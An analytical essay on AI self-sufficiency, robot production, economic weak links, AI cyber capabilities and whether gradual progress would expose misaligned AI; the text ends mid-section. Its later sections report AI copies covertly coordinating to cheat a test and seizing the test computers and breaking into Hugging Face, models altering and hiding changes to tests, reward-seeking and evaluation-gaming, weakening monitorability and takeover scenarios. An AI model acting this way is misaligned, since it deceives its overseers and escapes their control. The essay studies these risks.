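Robots improved quickly in 2026. On 10 November Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model for controlling them. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), a humanoid robot running the model worked on live production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. It took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and laid them in trays in the order each car needed. The company describes this as a pilot. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, and at that rate it would complete ten such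 jobs in a row without a failure only about two thirds of the time, so a person would still have to be present.

General-purpose language models can also control robots, though less well. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, has started testing them on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid. Researchers at Anthropic reported in July that language models mostly fail when they move a robot's joints directly, but do much better when they supervise a separate controller that has already learned to move the robot.

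Experts have underestimated some of this progress. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 challenges for humanoid robots, such as opening a door with a key and hanging up a dress shirt, and expected them to take years. Within months, a robot from the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* (2026). Fiddly work is still hard for robots. In July, DeepMind's previous model succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but only 36% of attempts to screw one in and 44% of attempts to tie a rubbish bag, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Most industrial robots still follow a script or a human operator, according to Epoch AI.

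Cotra thinks that robots are limited more by their control software than by their hardware, in which case better AI would make existing machines useful. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, agrees in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He points out that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later began using them for surgery. Amputees weld and farm with a simple split hook. A machine that can do skilled work under a person's control should also be able to do it under the control of an equally skilled AI.

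Binder's examples are persuasive about dexterity but don't address Lee's worry about upkeep. A human body works for decades and heals its own cuts, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory for someone to repair. Lee recalls writing six years ago that small delivery robots, which already worked well, were about to be everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a lot, but the robots are still far from everywhere. He suspects repairs and thin profits slowed the company more than any missing invention did.

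### How fast robots could multiply

Factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. In a report for Epoch AI, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) asked how quickly that number could rise if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The supply of reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, also limits production. If robot makers bought all the suitable reducers the world now produces, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year.

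Denain and Rivière think that if demand takes off at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. For a rough comparison with Cotra's guess, ten million robots could replace 30 million workers if each robot worked day and night and did the work of three people. At 5 to 10 million a year, factories would need one to two years to build them. The robots would also have to be able to do every job, be in the right places, and stay in working order.

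Their estimate assumes that human managers and workers run the expansion, and it sets aside robots that build robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which its authors call a rough research note, focuses on such robots. It predicts that AI will first direct human workers, watching and advising them through phones or other sensors. Bringing average workers closer to the best might double output, running every firm as well as the best firms might triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs might double it again. Together, these would increase output roughly tenfold. If that is right, Cotra's workers with earpieces could be an ordinary business arrangement long before any AI took over.

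Robots would then replace the workers and start to build more robots. Forethought estimates how quickly this would happen by comparing what factories produce with what they cost. Each year, American manufacturing adds value worth about half of the buildings and machines it uses. Factories that made only more factories would therefore double in about two years, and Forethought thinks better management by AI would cut this to a year or less. Since manufacturing usually gets cheaper with practice, it also expects robots to double in number one to five times before their growth rate doubles. If that takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. There would then be 512 times as many robots after a little over five years. Robots might eventually double in days or weeks, judging by how quickly some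 animals breed.

Binder reaches a similar starting speed from more detailed data, the US government's tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. If machines did all the work and the economy put everything it made into growing, output would double about once a year using the methods of 2017, with no new inventions.

Getting started would be slower, because the economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. In Binder's model, total output would take several years to double, and electricity generation about four. This is somewhat reassuring, because even on an optimistic reading of the economics, AI that could do all cognitive work would depend on people for years, though not for the 75 years in Jones and Tonetti's slower forecast.

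Binder also has an answer to weak links. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers whom machines had freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This is the two-task economy with workers free to change jobs. But the freed workers would still lack the unwritten skills of Taiwan's chip engineers, and Binder's tables omit such knowledge because they record only what firms buy from one another.

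### When AI stops needing people

AI is self-sufficient if it could keep itself running, repaired and supplied without human workers. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses a stricter test of whether AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every person died. She argues that an AI that killed everyone before passing this test would also be killing itself. But she warns that the danger could start earlier, because AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for physical work.

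No major industry is close to running without people. If nobody could do any farm work, tractors and harvesters would stand idle and output would fall to nothing, as it would have a thousand years ago. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls the first moment when an industry's machines could produce anything at all without people "adequacy". She thinks AI research may get there within a couple of years. Soon afterwards, she expects AI systems that can learn physical skills from far less data than they need now. Running their own supply chain would then mostly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots.

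New technology takes time to install, as hospitals and factories show. Cotra doubts that this will hold back the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because the industry is lightly regulated and adopts new technology readily. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and might arrive within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, a median of 50 years, and a 10–20% chance of never happening. Evidence from robots in 2026 has shifted somewhat toward Cotra's view, but it mostly concerns whether robots can do a task at all. Lee's doubts about cost and repairs will take longer to test.

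There may be no clear date when AI stops needing human workers. Cotra expects a period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain and nobody is sure whether AI could manage without them. Lee thinks specialised machines will do 95–99% of the work and people will do the rest. If so, the same amount of AI would need 300,000 to 1.5 million workers instead of 30 million.

Self-sufficient AI could survive without people, but it might still have no reason to attack them. The economist Joshua Gans made this case after a conference where many participants feared that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone to protect itself. Gans observed that people value AI too much to slow it down. He argued that people who value AI that highly won't threaten it, and an AI that faces no threat has no need to kill anyone. On this view, AI would have a motive to kill people in self-defense only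 after it lost its economic value.

The premise is questionable. Governments do restrict valuable AI. Binder notes that the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. People can also value AI in general and still regularly retire particular systems. And a system whose owners caught it pursuing its own goals would immediately lose much of its value to them, so Gans's argument is weakest for the systems people worry about most.

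*But why would the AI kill us?*, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives a different reason for an AI to fear people. Humanity, having built one superintelligence, could build another, and people who find AI valuable are more likely to try. Soares also argues that an AI with no concern for us would kill us as a side effect of using the planet's resources, for instance by building so many solar collectors around the sun that the Earth froze. For comparison, horses became far rarer after the car arrived, and those that remain are there partly because some people like them.

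Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that Soares had left out how little an AI would give up by sparing humanity. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by somewhere between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Leaving the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on strangers, wild animals and gods they don't believe in. Even a faint preference for or against keeping people alive could therefore determine whether an AI does so.

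Christiano still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%. He thought the most likely cause would be a war between AI systems, in which none could risk even a short delay. A weak AI might also kill many people to make its threats credible or because it couldn't control them any other way. An AI that still needed tens of millions of workers could threaten or kill a great many other people. Soares answered that the post was only about an AI that didn't care about us at all, and he doubted that AI systems would fight long wars over resources.

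Christiano finds a chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. He cares about what humanity could go on to build as well as whether people survive.

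## How easily one broken link can damage an economy

An AI that wanted to run the world would have to keep mines, power stations and chip factories working, but an AI that only wanted to do harm, or a person using one, would need to stop just one of them. Jones, who holds the weak-link view himself, raises this objection because if every task is essential, AI's harms can arrive quickly even though its benefits arrive slowly.

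Jones compares production to a chain of twenty links, where breaking any one makes the whole chain useless. In a June 2026 podcast interview that McDowell (2026) presents for Stanford, Jones says this idea changed his mind. He had been relieved when the simulations showed explosive growth arriving late, because he thought his children's generation would have twenty or thirty years to adapt and that an AI able to build a dangerous virus was just as far away. He then realised that only the benefits would be delayed, and he is now probably more worried than he was a year earlier.

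Jones's examples are mostly about people misusing AI. In the essay's abstract, he mentions attacks on the financial system and on a virology laboratory. In the interview, he adds the electricity grid and bank customers who find their balances have gone to zero. He thinks the world has survived nuclear weapons so far partly because very few people could launch them. If AI gave everyone on Earth a comparable button, and only one person in a billion wanted to press it, that would still be eight people.

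Jones also allows for a model that itself decides to attack the grid. The damage would be the same whoever caused it, so this part of the objection applies to misaligned AI as well as misuse. The motive applies less well, because a terrorist may want the damage for its own sake, while a misaligned AI would usually want something else and would cause damage only if that helped it or if it didn't care about the harm.

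### What losing one task costs

In the weak-link formula, losing most of a task's supply can reduce output far more than expanding that supply can raise it. With σ at 0.3, an unlimited supply of software, or of any other task with a 2% cost share, raises output by only about 0.9%, while losing 90% of the task's supply cuts output by about 51%. The loss figures are an illustration and do not come from Jones.

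In the formula, the task's term starts at 0.02 and the term for the rest of the economy at 0.98. At a σ of 0.3, cutting the task to a tenth multiplies its term by 10 to the power 7/3, or about 215, making it 4.3. The two terms then sum to about 5.3, and raising that to the power −3/7 gives an output of 0.49.

| Change to a task with a 2% cost share | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
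| Unlimited supply | +0.9% | +2.0% | +4.8% |
| A tenth lost | −0.2% | −0.2% | −0.2% |
| Half lost | −3.3% | −2.0% | −1.6% |
| Nine tenths lost | −51% | −15% | −7% |
| 99% lost | −95% | −66% | −24% |

Small losses in a task reduce output by about as much as the task's share of spending would suggest, whatever the value of σ. Large losses can reduce it far more, because spending is a poor guide to how much an economy needs something. For example, software and clean water are cheap partly because they are plentiful.

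The results depend on three assumptions. The first is that σ stays fixed, when it probably starts very low and rises. A hospital whose records system fails can't switch to paper that afternoon, but it can within a few weeks. The formula is therefore likely to understate the damage in the first days and overstate it later.

The damage also depends on how long the loss lasts. If the task came back after a week, a 51% fall in output would reduce the year's output by about 1%, and people could make up some of that by working overtime. Some harm would be permanent, though, such as the deaths of patients while a hospital's systems were down.

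Finally, nobody finds a workaround. This is the assumption that real economies violate most often.

The table also shows that a higher σ gives larger benefits and milder damage, which is a difficulty for anyone who expects both slow growth and easy recovery from attacks. If firms can quickly get round a broken link, they might also get round the bottlenecks that are supposed to slow AI. One possible answer is that it is easier to replace something that existed last week than to automate a task no machine has ever done.

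### Germany without Russian gas

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany got about a third of its energy from Russia, and its energy imports from all countries cost about 2% of GDP, according to a column on the economics site VoxEU. Politicians and industry argued over what would happen if the Russian supply stopped. In *What if?*, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) forecast that GDP would fall by between 0.5% and 3%, and pointed out that it had fallen by 4.5% in the pandemic year of 2020. In *Economic Consequences of a Sudden Stop of Energy Imports*, Krebs (2022) estimated that an embargo on gas alone would cost between 3.2% and 8% of GDP, as shortages at factories that use a lot of gas spread to their customers.

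The formula shows roughly why forecasts could differ so much. Losing a third of an input with a 2% cost share reduces output by 1.3% if σ is 0.3, and by 6% if σ is 0.1. Neither forecast came from this calculation, but both sides had to judge how easily firms could do without what they lost.

Russia cut off Germany's gas in the summer of 2022. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, found that Germany replaced much of it with gas from other countries, and that households and firms adapted. GDP figures showed that the economy had withstood the loss, according to ECONtribute's *How Germany Made It Through Winter Without Russian Gas* (2023). Moll and Schularick were among the original forecasters, so they were assessing their own forecast, but the economist Tarek Hassan agreed that it had been right. In *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* (2023), he said that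 the cut-off may have been a major shock for the chemical company BASF but not for the whole economy.

This is good evidence against treating a modern economy as a chain that fails when one link breaks, but weaker evidence about an economy under deliberate attack. Germany lost at most about a third of its energy, had months of warning and could buy gas from other countries. Moll and colleagues maintain that it would also have coped with a cutoff in April 2022, but nobody could test that. An attacker could strike without warning, choose inputs that are hard to replace and hit several at once. If the weakness were in software used worldwide, there might be no unaffected country to buy from.

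The supply failures of the Covid period are a somewhat harsher test, because many links weakened at once in many countries. Jones uses them as an example of weak links. In 2021 carmakers stopped assembly lines because they couldn't get enough chips, which make up a small part of the cost of a car. Buyers waited months and paid more, yet most economies grew that year. As with BASF, the shortage was disastrous for some firms but did little damage to the economy as a whole.

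We can learn little from either case about Jones's virology laboratory. A serious epidemic reduces the number of people who can work, and labour receives about two thirds of GDP. In the formula with σ at 0.3, losing a tenth of all labour reduces output by about 7%, compared with 0.2% for losing a tenth of a task with a 2% share. Other countries could not make up the shortage by sending healthy workers if their own people were ill too. The deaths would matter far more than the lost output.

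### When money stops working

Hassan's main comment on the gas forecasts was that good policy had been essential, because such forecasts assume that prices and incentives keep working. When gas became expensive, a German factory could use less of it, buy a substitute or stop making its least profitable products, because it knew the price and could pay its suppliers. An attack on banks or payment systems would damage the economy's ability to adapt to other kinds of damage. That makes Jones's example of the financial system more worrying than the sector's share of GDP would suggest. The severity would depend on how fast banks could restore their records and whether customers believed them.

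AI could also cause a financial crisis without an attack. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) argues that AI will amplify the old causes of crises, such as banks borrowing too much, rather than create new ones. Financial firms try to make money on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and to survive on the other. When a shock hits, a firm's AI must decide whether to stay in the market or run. If it judges the shock to be minor, it buys what others are selling, which calms the market. If it expects a crisis, it should sell before anyone else does, because the first seller gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt. Other firms' AIs reason the same way, and a crisis that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours.

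The AI systems are most likely to be wrong at that point. The typical rich country has a systemic financial crisis only one year in 43, and each differs from the last, so an AI has little to learn from. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to make ordinary days calmer and extreme ones worse. Their argument is mostly theoretical, although they point to earlier episodes in which trading programs sped up a fall, including the stock market crash of 19 October 1987, the largest one-day fall on record.

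They list misalignment as one of four ways AI could make the financial system more fragile, along with malicious use, users who trust AI too much and the dominance of a few AI suppliers. But trading systems don't need hidden goals to cause a crash. Many of them could cause one by selling everything at the same time, even if each was doing what its owner wanted by trying to save them. Testing each system separately, which is Hanson's main safeguard, could easily miss this.

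Danielsson and Uthemann propose that central banks and regulators build their own AI systems and connect them to those of private firms, so that the authorities can rehearse a crisis and see how the firms' systems would respond. They warn that the authorities are already losing an arms race with firms that spend far more on AI, and that firms would learn to game the regulators' system too.

### AI that attacks and defends software

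An attack is also a chain of essential steps, so weak links can hold attackers back. Someone who uses AI to design a biological virus may still need a laboratory and people who can work in it. But every step of an attack on software can take place on a computer, so AI may be able to do all of them.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) covers two of those steps, finding weaknesses in software and exploiting them. It reviews the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 so they could secure their own systems. On an index of about fifteen tests, most of them about exploiting weaknesses, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, the British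 government's testing body, also reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. According to Epoch AI, the model completed one of these simulations in three out of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

The evidence on finding weaknesses is less clear. In May, the number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations disclosed was 262% above its 2025 level. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that the number reached about 1,500 in June, more than 3.5 times the record before the model's release. But organisations were also spending much more on looking for flaws, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic, and older models might have found many of the same ones. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, tried the model after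 other AI tools had already examined the code. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

These disclosures are mostly defenders' work. Anthropic's partners say they have found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and attackers can't use a flaw that a company has already fixed. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models did a year's worth of its security testing in under three weeks. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and other signatories of an open letter called the present a "defenders' window" and predicted more numerous and more complicated AI attacks in the following months, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). The window may be short, because strong models spread beyond selected users. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reports a June warning from the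 cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and reads it as a sign that the agencies no longer think it possible to keep these abilities from malicious users.

Bottlenecks also slow defence against cyberattacks. AI can find a software flaw in minutes and perhaps write the patch, but someone at each hospital, bank and water company has to install it. Slow adoption, which reassures Cowen in other contexts, makes this worse, because an organisation that takes two years to approve a new tool may also be slow to approve a patch. Epoch AI concluded that if models like Mythos became widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

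Suppose an economy has a hundred essential systems, and each has a 99% chance of getting through a year without a crippling attack, independently of the others. The chance that all of them get through is only 37%. If defenders raise each system's chance to 99.9%, the chance that all of them get through rises to 90%. When an economy depends on every one of these systems, defenders have to improve almost all of them, and AI that does the same dull checks on each system is well suited to that.

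The same kind of ability has now appeared in mathematics. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist attack by quantum computers. Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding their methods. They now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, instead of several years from now.

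Cryptography is close to Jones's idea of a link whose failure would harm the whole chain, since banks, shops and governments use the same few methods. This time the people who found the weaknesses wanted them fixed and a replacement already existed, but neither is guaranteed next time. People also disagree about whether companies should look for such weaknesses. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend this research. The companies reply that stopping legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

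Most of this evidence concerns what people can do with AI. The closest thing to a case of misaligned AI came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. The incident affected one company and did limited damage, but AI can evidently break into a company without its makers wanting it to, so it is somewhat less reassuring that Jones's examples involve malicious people.

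Faster attacks also increase the pressure to hand decisions to AI. A company that has to repair a flaw within hours may let an AI system change its most important software without human approval. If that system is misaligned, it already has access that an attacker would have to steal.

### Damage is not control

Halving output would be a calamity. An economy that had been growing at 2% a year would fall back to its output of about 35 years earlier, and life would be much worse than it was then, because farms, shops and hospitals wouldn't be set up to run on so little. Even so, people lived through the Great Depression, and Jones points out that American incomes were back on their old trend a decade later. A cyberattack could contribute to a loss from which humanity never recovered, for example by disabling a nuclear-armed country's warning systems during a crisis, but the weak-link formula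 doesn't show that it would.

Breaking something also doesn't give the attacker control of it. An AI that shut down a country's grid would have no more electricity than anyone else there, and people would have a strong reason to hunt for the AI. Jones's objection is therefore weaker for a system that has long-term plans and still depends on human workers.

An AI might get around this by doing only local damage, since copies running in one country could black out another and lose little. It might also get what it wanted by threatening a blackout, and it would gain more from a working economy than from a ruined one. But people would have to believe the threat and give in, and making it would reveal that the AI was hostile.

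## Whether a slower transition would reveal misbehaving AI

If an AI system's behavior reveals that it is misaligned while people can still stop it, they can study what went wrong and correct the next one. The fourth step of the argument depends on this happening, probably many times, during the slow period.

### Trial and error

The hope that a slower transition would reveal misbehaving AI comes from how engineers usually make things safe. As long as no system goes from an experiment to something nobody can stop within days, no single release has to be perfect, because a company can watch a flawed system fail and repair it. Chatbots have more or less followed this pattern. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users, and Microsoft reined it in within days. Grok's outburst two years later was worse, but everybody could see it within hours.

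The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, compares AI with aviation. He says there is no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. If metal fatigue in an engine brings one down, the authorities require engine inspections. Engineers can also learn without a crash, because they test, build in redundancy and monitor for anything unusual. Decker expects the same gradual fixes to work for AI, and thinks that researching alignment before the systems exist is like working out how to keep flying saucers from crashing.

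People made aviation very safe by learning from failures, without having to foresee every fault. A slow transition would give AI developers more time to do the same.

### Fifty chances to notice

Suppose that misaligned AI systems cause 50 incidents during the slow period, and that people have a 5% chance of recognising each one as misalignment, independently of the others. These figures are illustrative and don't come from any study. The chance that people miss all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so they have about a 92% chance of catching at least one. In this example, even poor supervision is likely to catch a misaligned system because there are so many incidents.

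| Number of incidents | 5% chance of catching each | 1% chance of catching each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 39% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |

As the table shows, a slower transition is much less reassuring if incidents are rarer or harder to spot. A misaligned system that understands its situation could make them both rarer and harder to spot by misbehaving only when it expected to succeed and thought people were least likely to notice. Similarly, a system that still needs human workers has a reason to wait until it no longer needs them.

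Scott Alexander answers Decker with a story. Decker falls into Hell, where slow and rather stupid demons put him to clerical work and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, and he soon stops doing either. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him and of each of his friends, all stronger than any demon. They aren't worried, because beatings have always worked. One demon suggests having some of the copies report on the others. Another suggests requiring slave traders to insure against damage their slaves cause, which is close to what Hanson proposes for AI.

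Obedience under threat of punishment predicts little about behavior once the threat is gone. But the story assumes that AI systems, like Decker, have aims of their own that punishment doesn't change, and Decker would presumably deny this. If an AI's mistakes served no aim, it would have no reason to hold off making them until the threat was gone.

Hiding misbehaviour also takes skill, because a system has to know when somebody is watching and every copy has to keep up the pretence. The first systems to try would probably be bad at it, and in a gradual transition people would meet those first. This seems to me the best answer to the worry about concealment, though it works only if developers then remove the motive and don't just train away the clumsiness. Nate Soares told the political scientist Yascha Mounk about users whose AI system had altered the tests that checked its work. The system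 admitted the mistake, then did it again and hid what it had done. User reports are weak evidence, but Paul Christiano has described a similar pattern in training. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), which presents his recent lectures, reports that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise them for cheating.

### Copies that fail together

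The calculation also treats the incidents as independent. Even aeroplane failures aren't independent, because aircraft of the same model share its defects. Regulators grounded every Boeing 737 MAX after two crashed within five months. The problem is larger with AI, because a company may run tens of thousands of copies of the same model, all with the same blind spots. Suppose the 50 incidents come from five models, and the copies of each model are either all caught or all missed. People then have only five independent chances, and the probability of catching anything falls from 92% to 23%. But once investigators have caught one copy, they know what to look for in the rest.

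Copies can also work together. Alexander summarises METR's investigation of the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, which grew out of a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had assigned 898 problems to tens of thousands of copies, most of them of one experimental model. Each ran on its own computer and was not supposed to interact with the others. In June some of the copies found a way to communicate. OpenAI noticed the unusual traffic and shut it down, but did not work out what was going on. In July the copies found another way. About 1,200 of them shared a message board, realised that some of the problems were impossible, and agreed to look for a way to cheat. By the end, according to Christiano and Wiblin, the agents had taken over the computers running the test.

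The incident OpenAI caught in June counts as caught in the calculation, but catching it didn't help much because the company closed the channel without finding the cause. Suppose people find the cause of only 30% of the incidents they catch. Each incident then has a 1.5% chance of teaching them what they need to know, and the chance that at least one of 50 independent incidents does so is 53%.

The hack also partly supports the hopeful case, because people noticed it, survived it and investigated it in detail. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano said that this and similar events had done "very small-scale harms", though he thought much more powerful systems behaving the same way might do irreversible ones. In his lectures he argued that the hack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main things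 missing were a view of people as obstacles and the ambition to take full control.

### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

Developers now train models largely by reinforcement learning. A program called a grader scores what the model does, and training strengthens whatever produced the high scores. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or to work out what the grader will reward and do that. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two kinds of model act identically, so developers can't tell them apart by watching.

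*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders value honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and breaking it to finish a coding task. The table gives the share of cases in which it broke the promise.

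| What the model had learned about the grader | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| It rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| It rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly followed the grader's preferences on matters such as programming style, although the strength of the trend varied by test. Their behaviour changed much less when the choice was between two parties other than the grader.

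These versions were not products, and safety training might have changed the results. The documents also seem to have made early versions more honest in general, whichever party they described as wanting honesty. So the 87% is weak evidence of how often a released chatbot breaks its promises. The 9% is more worrying, because anyone who tested the late version while it believed the grader rewarded honesty would have thought it very honest.

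Retraining may not help either. A model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gets full marks, so training has nothing to correct. If developers catch the model misbehaving and train against that, it may just learn more about what they reward. Højmark and colleagues think more reinforcement learning is likely to make the problem worse, because guessing what the grader will reward earns high scores on almost any task.

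An Anthropic experiment from August 2026 shows how ordinary tests can miss a fault (Astral Codex Ten, *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, 2026). Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on the worst practice tasks they could find. It cheated freely when it had a benchmark to beat, but on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the normal model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It would do such things only when its instructions mentioned a grade and it could see a grader.

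In an earlier experiment in 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it became nasty about nearly everything, even advising a bored user to try expired medicines. Almost any test would expose a model like that, but exposing Hacker Opus took the right test. It behaved well in ordinary conversation, which is some comfort but also means that most users would never have had anything to report.

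### A falling chance of detection

Developers often use one AI system to monitor another. The monitor reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and blocks anything that looks harmful. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute predicted that the properties that make agents possible to monitor would weaken unless somebody intervened, and it has since tracked them while testing new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

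This is good evidence because the institute does its own testing and doesn't sell the models. But it concerns whether people could catch a misbehaving system, and a model that is hard to monitor may not be misbehaving. Taylor and colleagues do say that systems have sometimes misbehaved recently, including once during the institute's own tests.

Extra years help less if detection keeps getting harder. Suppose five incidents occur each year, and the chance of catching each one is 5% in the first year and halves each year after that. The chance of catching at least one is 36% after three years and 40% after ten, and later years would add almost nothing. Halving every year is my assumption and could be far too pessimistic. But the example shows why slower AI progress would help more than slower GDP growth, since it would give people time to improve their monitoring before the next generation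 of models arrived.

### Whether early lessons carry over

Yudkowsky and Soares think that people could catch and fix many weak systems and still be unprepared for a strong one. In a 2023 TED talk, Yudkowsky said it was a lot to ask that humanity get an unprecedented engineering problem right "on the first critical try". The critical try is the first system powerful enough to take control of the world if its makers have got its goals wrong. Every earlier system is too weak to do so, so its good behaviour doesn't show what a system would do with that power. A powerful misaligned system would also be harder to investigate than a crashed aeroplane, because it would work against the investigators.

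One reply is that there will be no critical try. If each generation of AI is only a little stronger than the last and takes on only a little more responsibility, the lessons from one generation need only carry over to the next. No single system would be far ahead of the other systems and institutions around it. Another reply is that there will be a critical try, but people will probably be much better prepared by then, partly because earlier AI systems will have helped with the research.

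Those who side with Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that progress will be gradual. A system's abilities may grow smoothly while its best course of action changes abruptly, because at some point revolt goes from hopeless to promising. This argument answers the first reply well but is weaker against the second, which depends on whether people could trust the help they got from earlier systems.

The bank could test its clerk by leaving the vault apparently unlocked, and researchers can likewise offer an AI system false opportunities to misbehave. These tests are informative only if the system believes the opportunity is real. Højmark and colleagues collected cases in which models recognised such a choice as a test and picked the answer they thought the evaluators wanted. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through training instead of just telling them what the grader preferred.

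How much people learn from weaker systems probably depends on how long they have with systems close to the dangerous level. Investigators often need a year or more to explain an air crash. At the rate METR has measured since 2023, the tasks that AI can complete become about seven times as long in a year. If an AI failure took that long to explain, the developer would have long since replaced the system that failed.

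### Christiano's warning

In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within the next three years. He helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human feedback, later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. He put the odds of a takeover at roughly even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He expects the actual risk to be lower because he doesn't think they will go quite that fast, but he still calls it exceptionally high.

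He has no model behind these numbers and told the audience that any figure is a subjective opinion. His figures have also moved quickly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) reports that two months later he thought the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. The two things that had changed his mind most were AI's performance in mathematics and computer science, and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Both mainly mean that people have less time to find out whether AI systems are becoming more hostile, and neither shows directly that they are.

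He doesn't expect a natural slowdown to provide that time, either. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he says progress can't continue at this pace indefinitely, but he sees no sign that it will slow in the next four years.

Christiano's warning can be read as support for the claim that trouble will be visible. He told the audience that the field had already seen roughly what one might expect to see shortly before something very bad happened. But he also said on Patel's podcast that methods of risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough for people to notice when things started to go wrong, or to respond properly. In Cold Takes' *why would ai aim to defeat humanity*, Holden Karnofsky had predicted warning signs that "could easily be confusing and ambiguous", at a time when companies had strong reasons to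 hurry. The Hugging Face hack fits this description. It came from an experimental model in a badly designed test with impossible problems, so people who want an innocent explanation can find one. Even if a warning were clear, it would still be uncertain how governments and firms would respond.

### Checking becomes the scarce step

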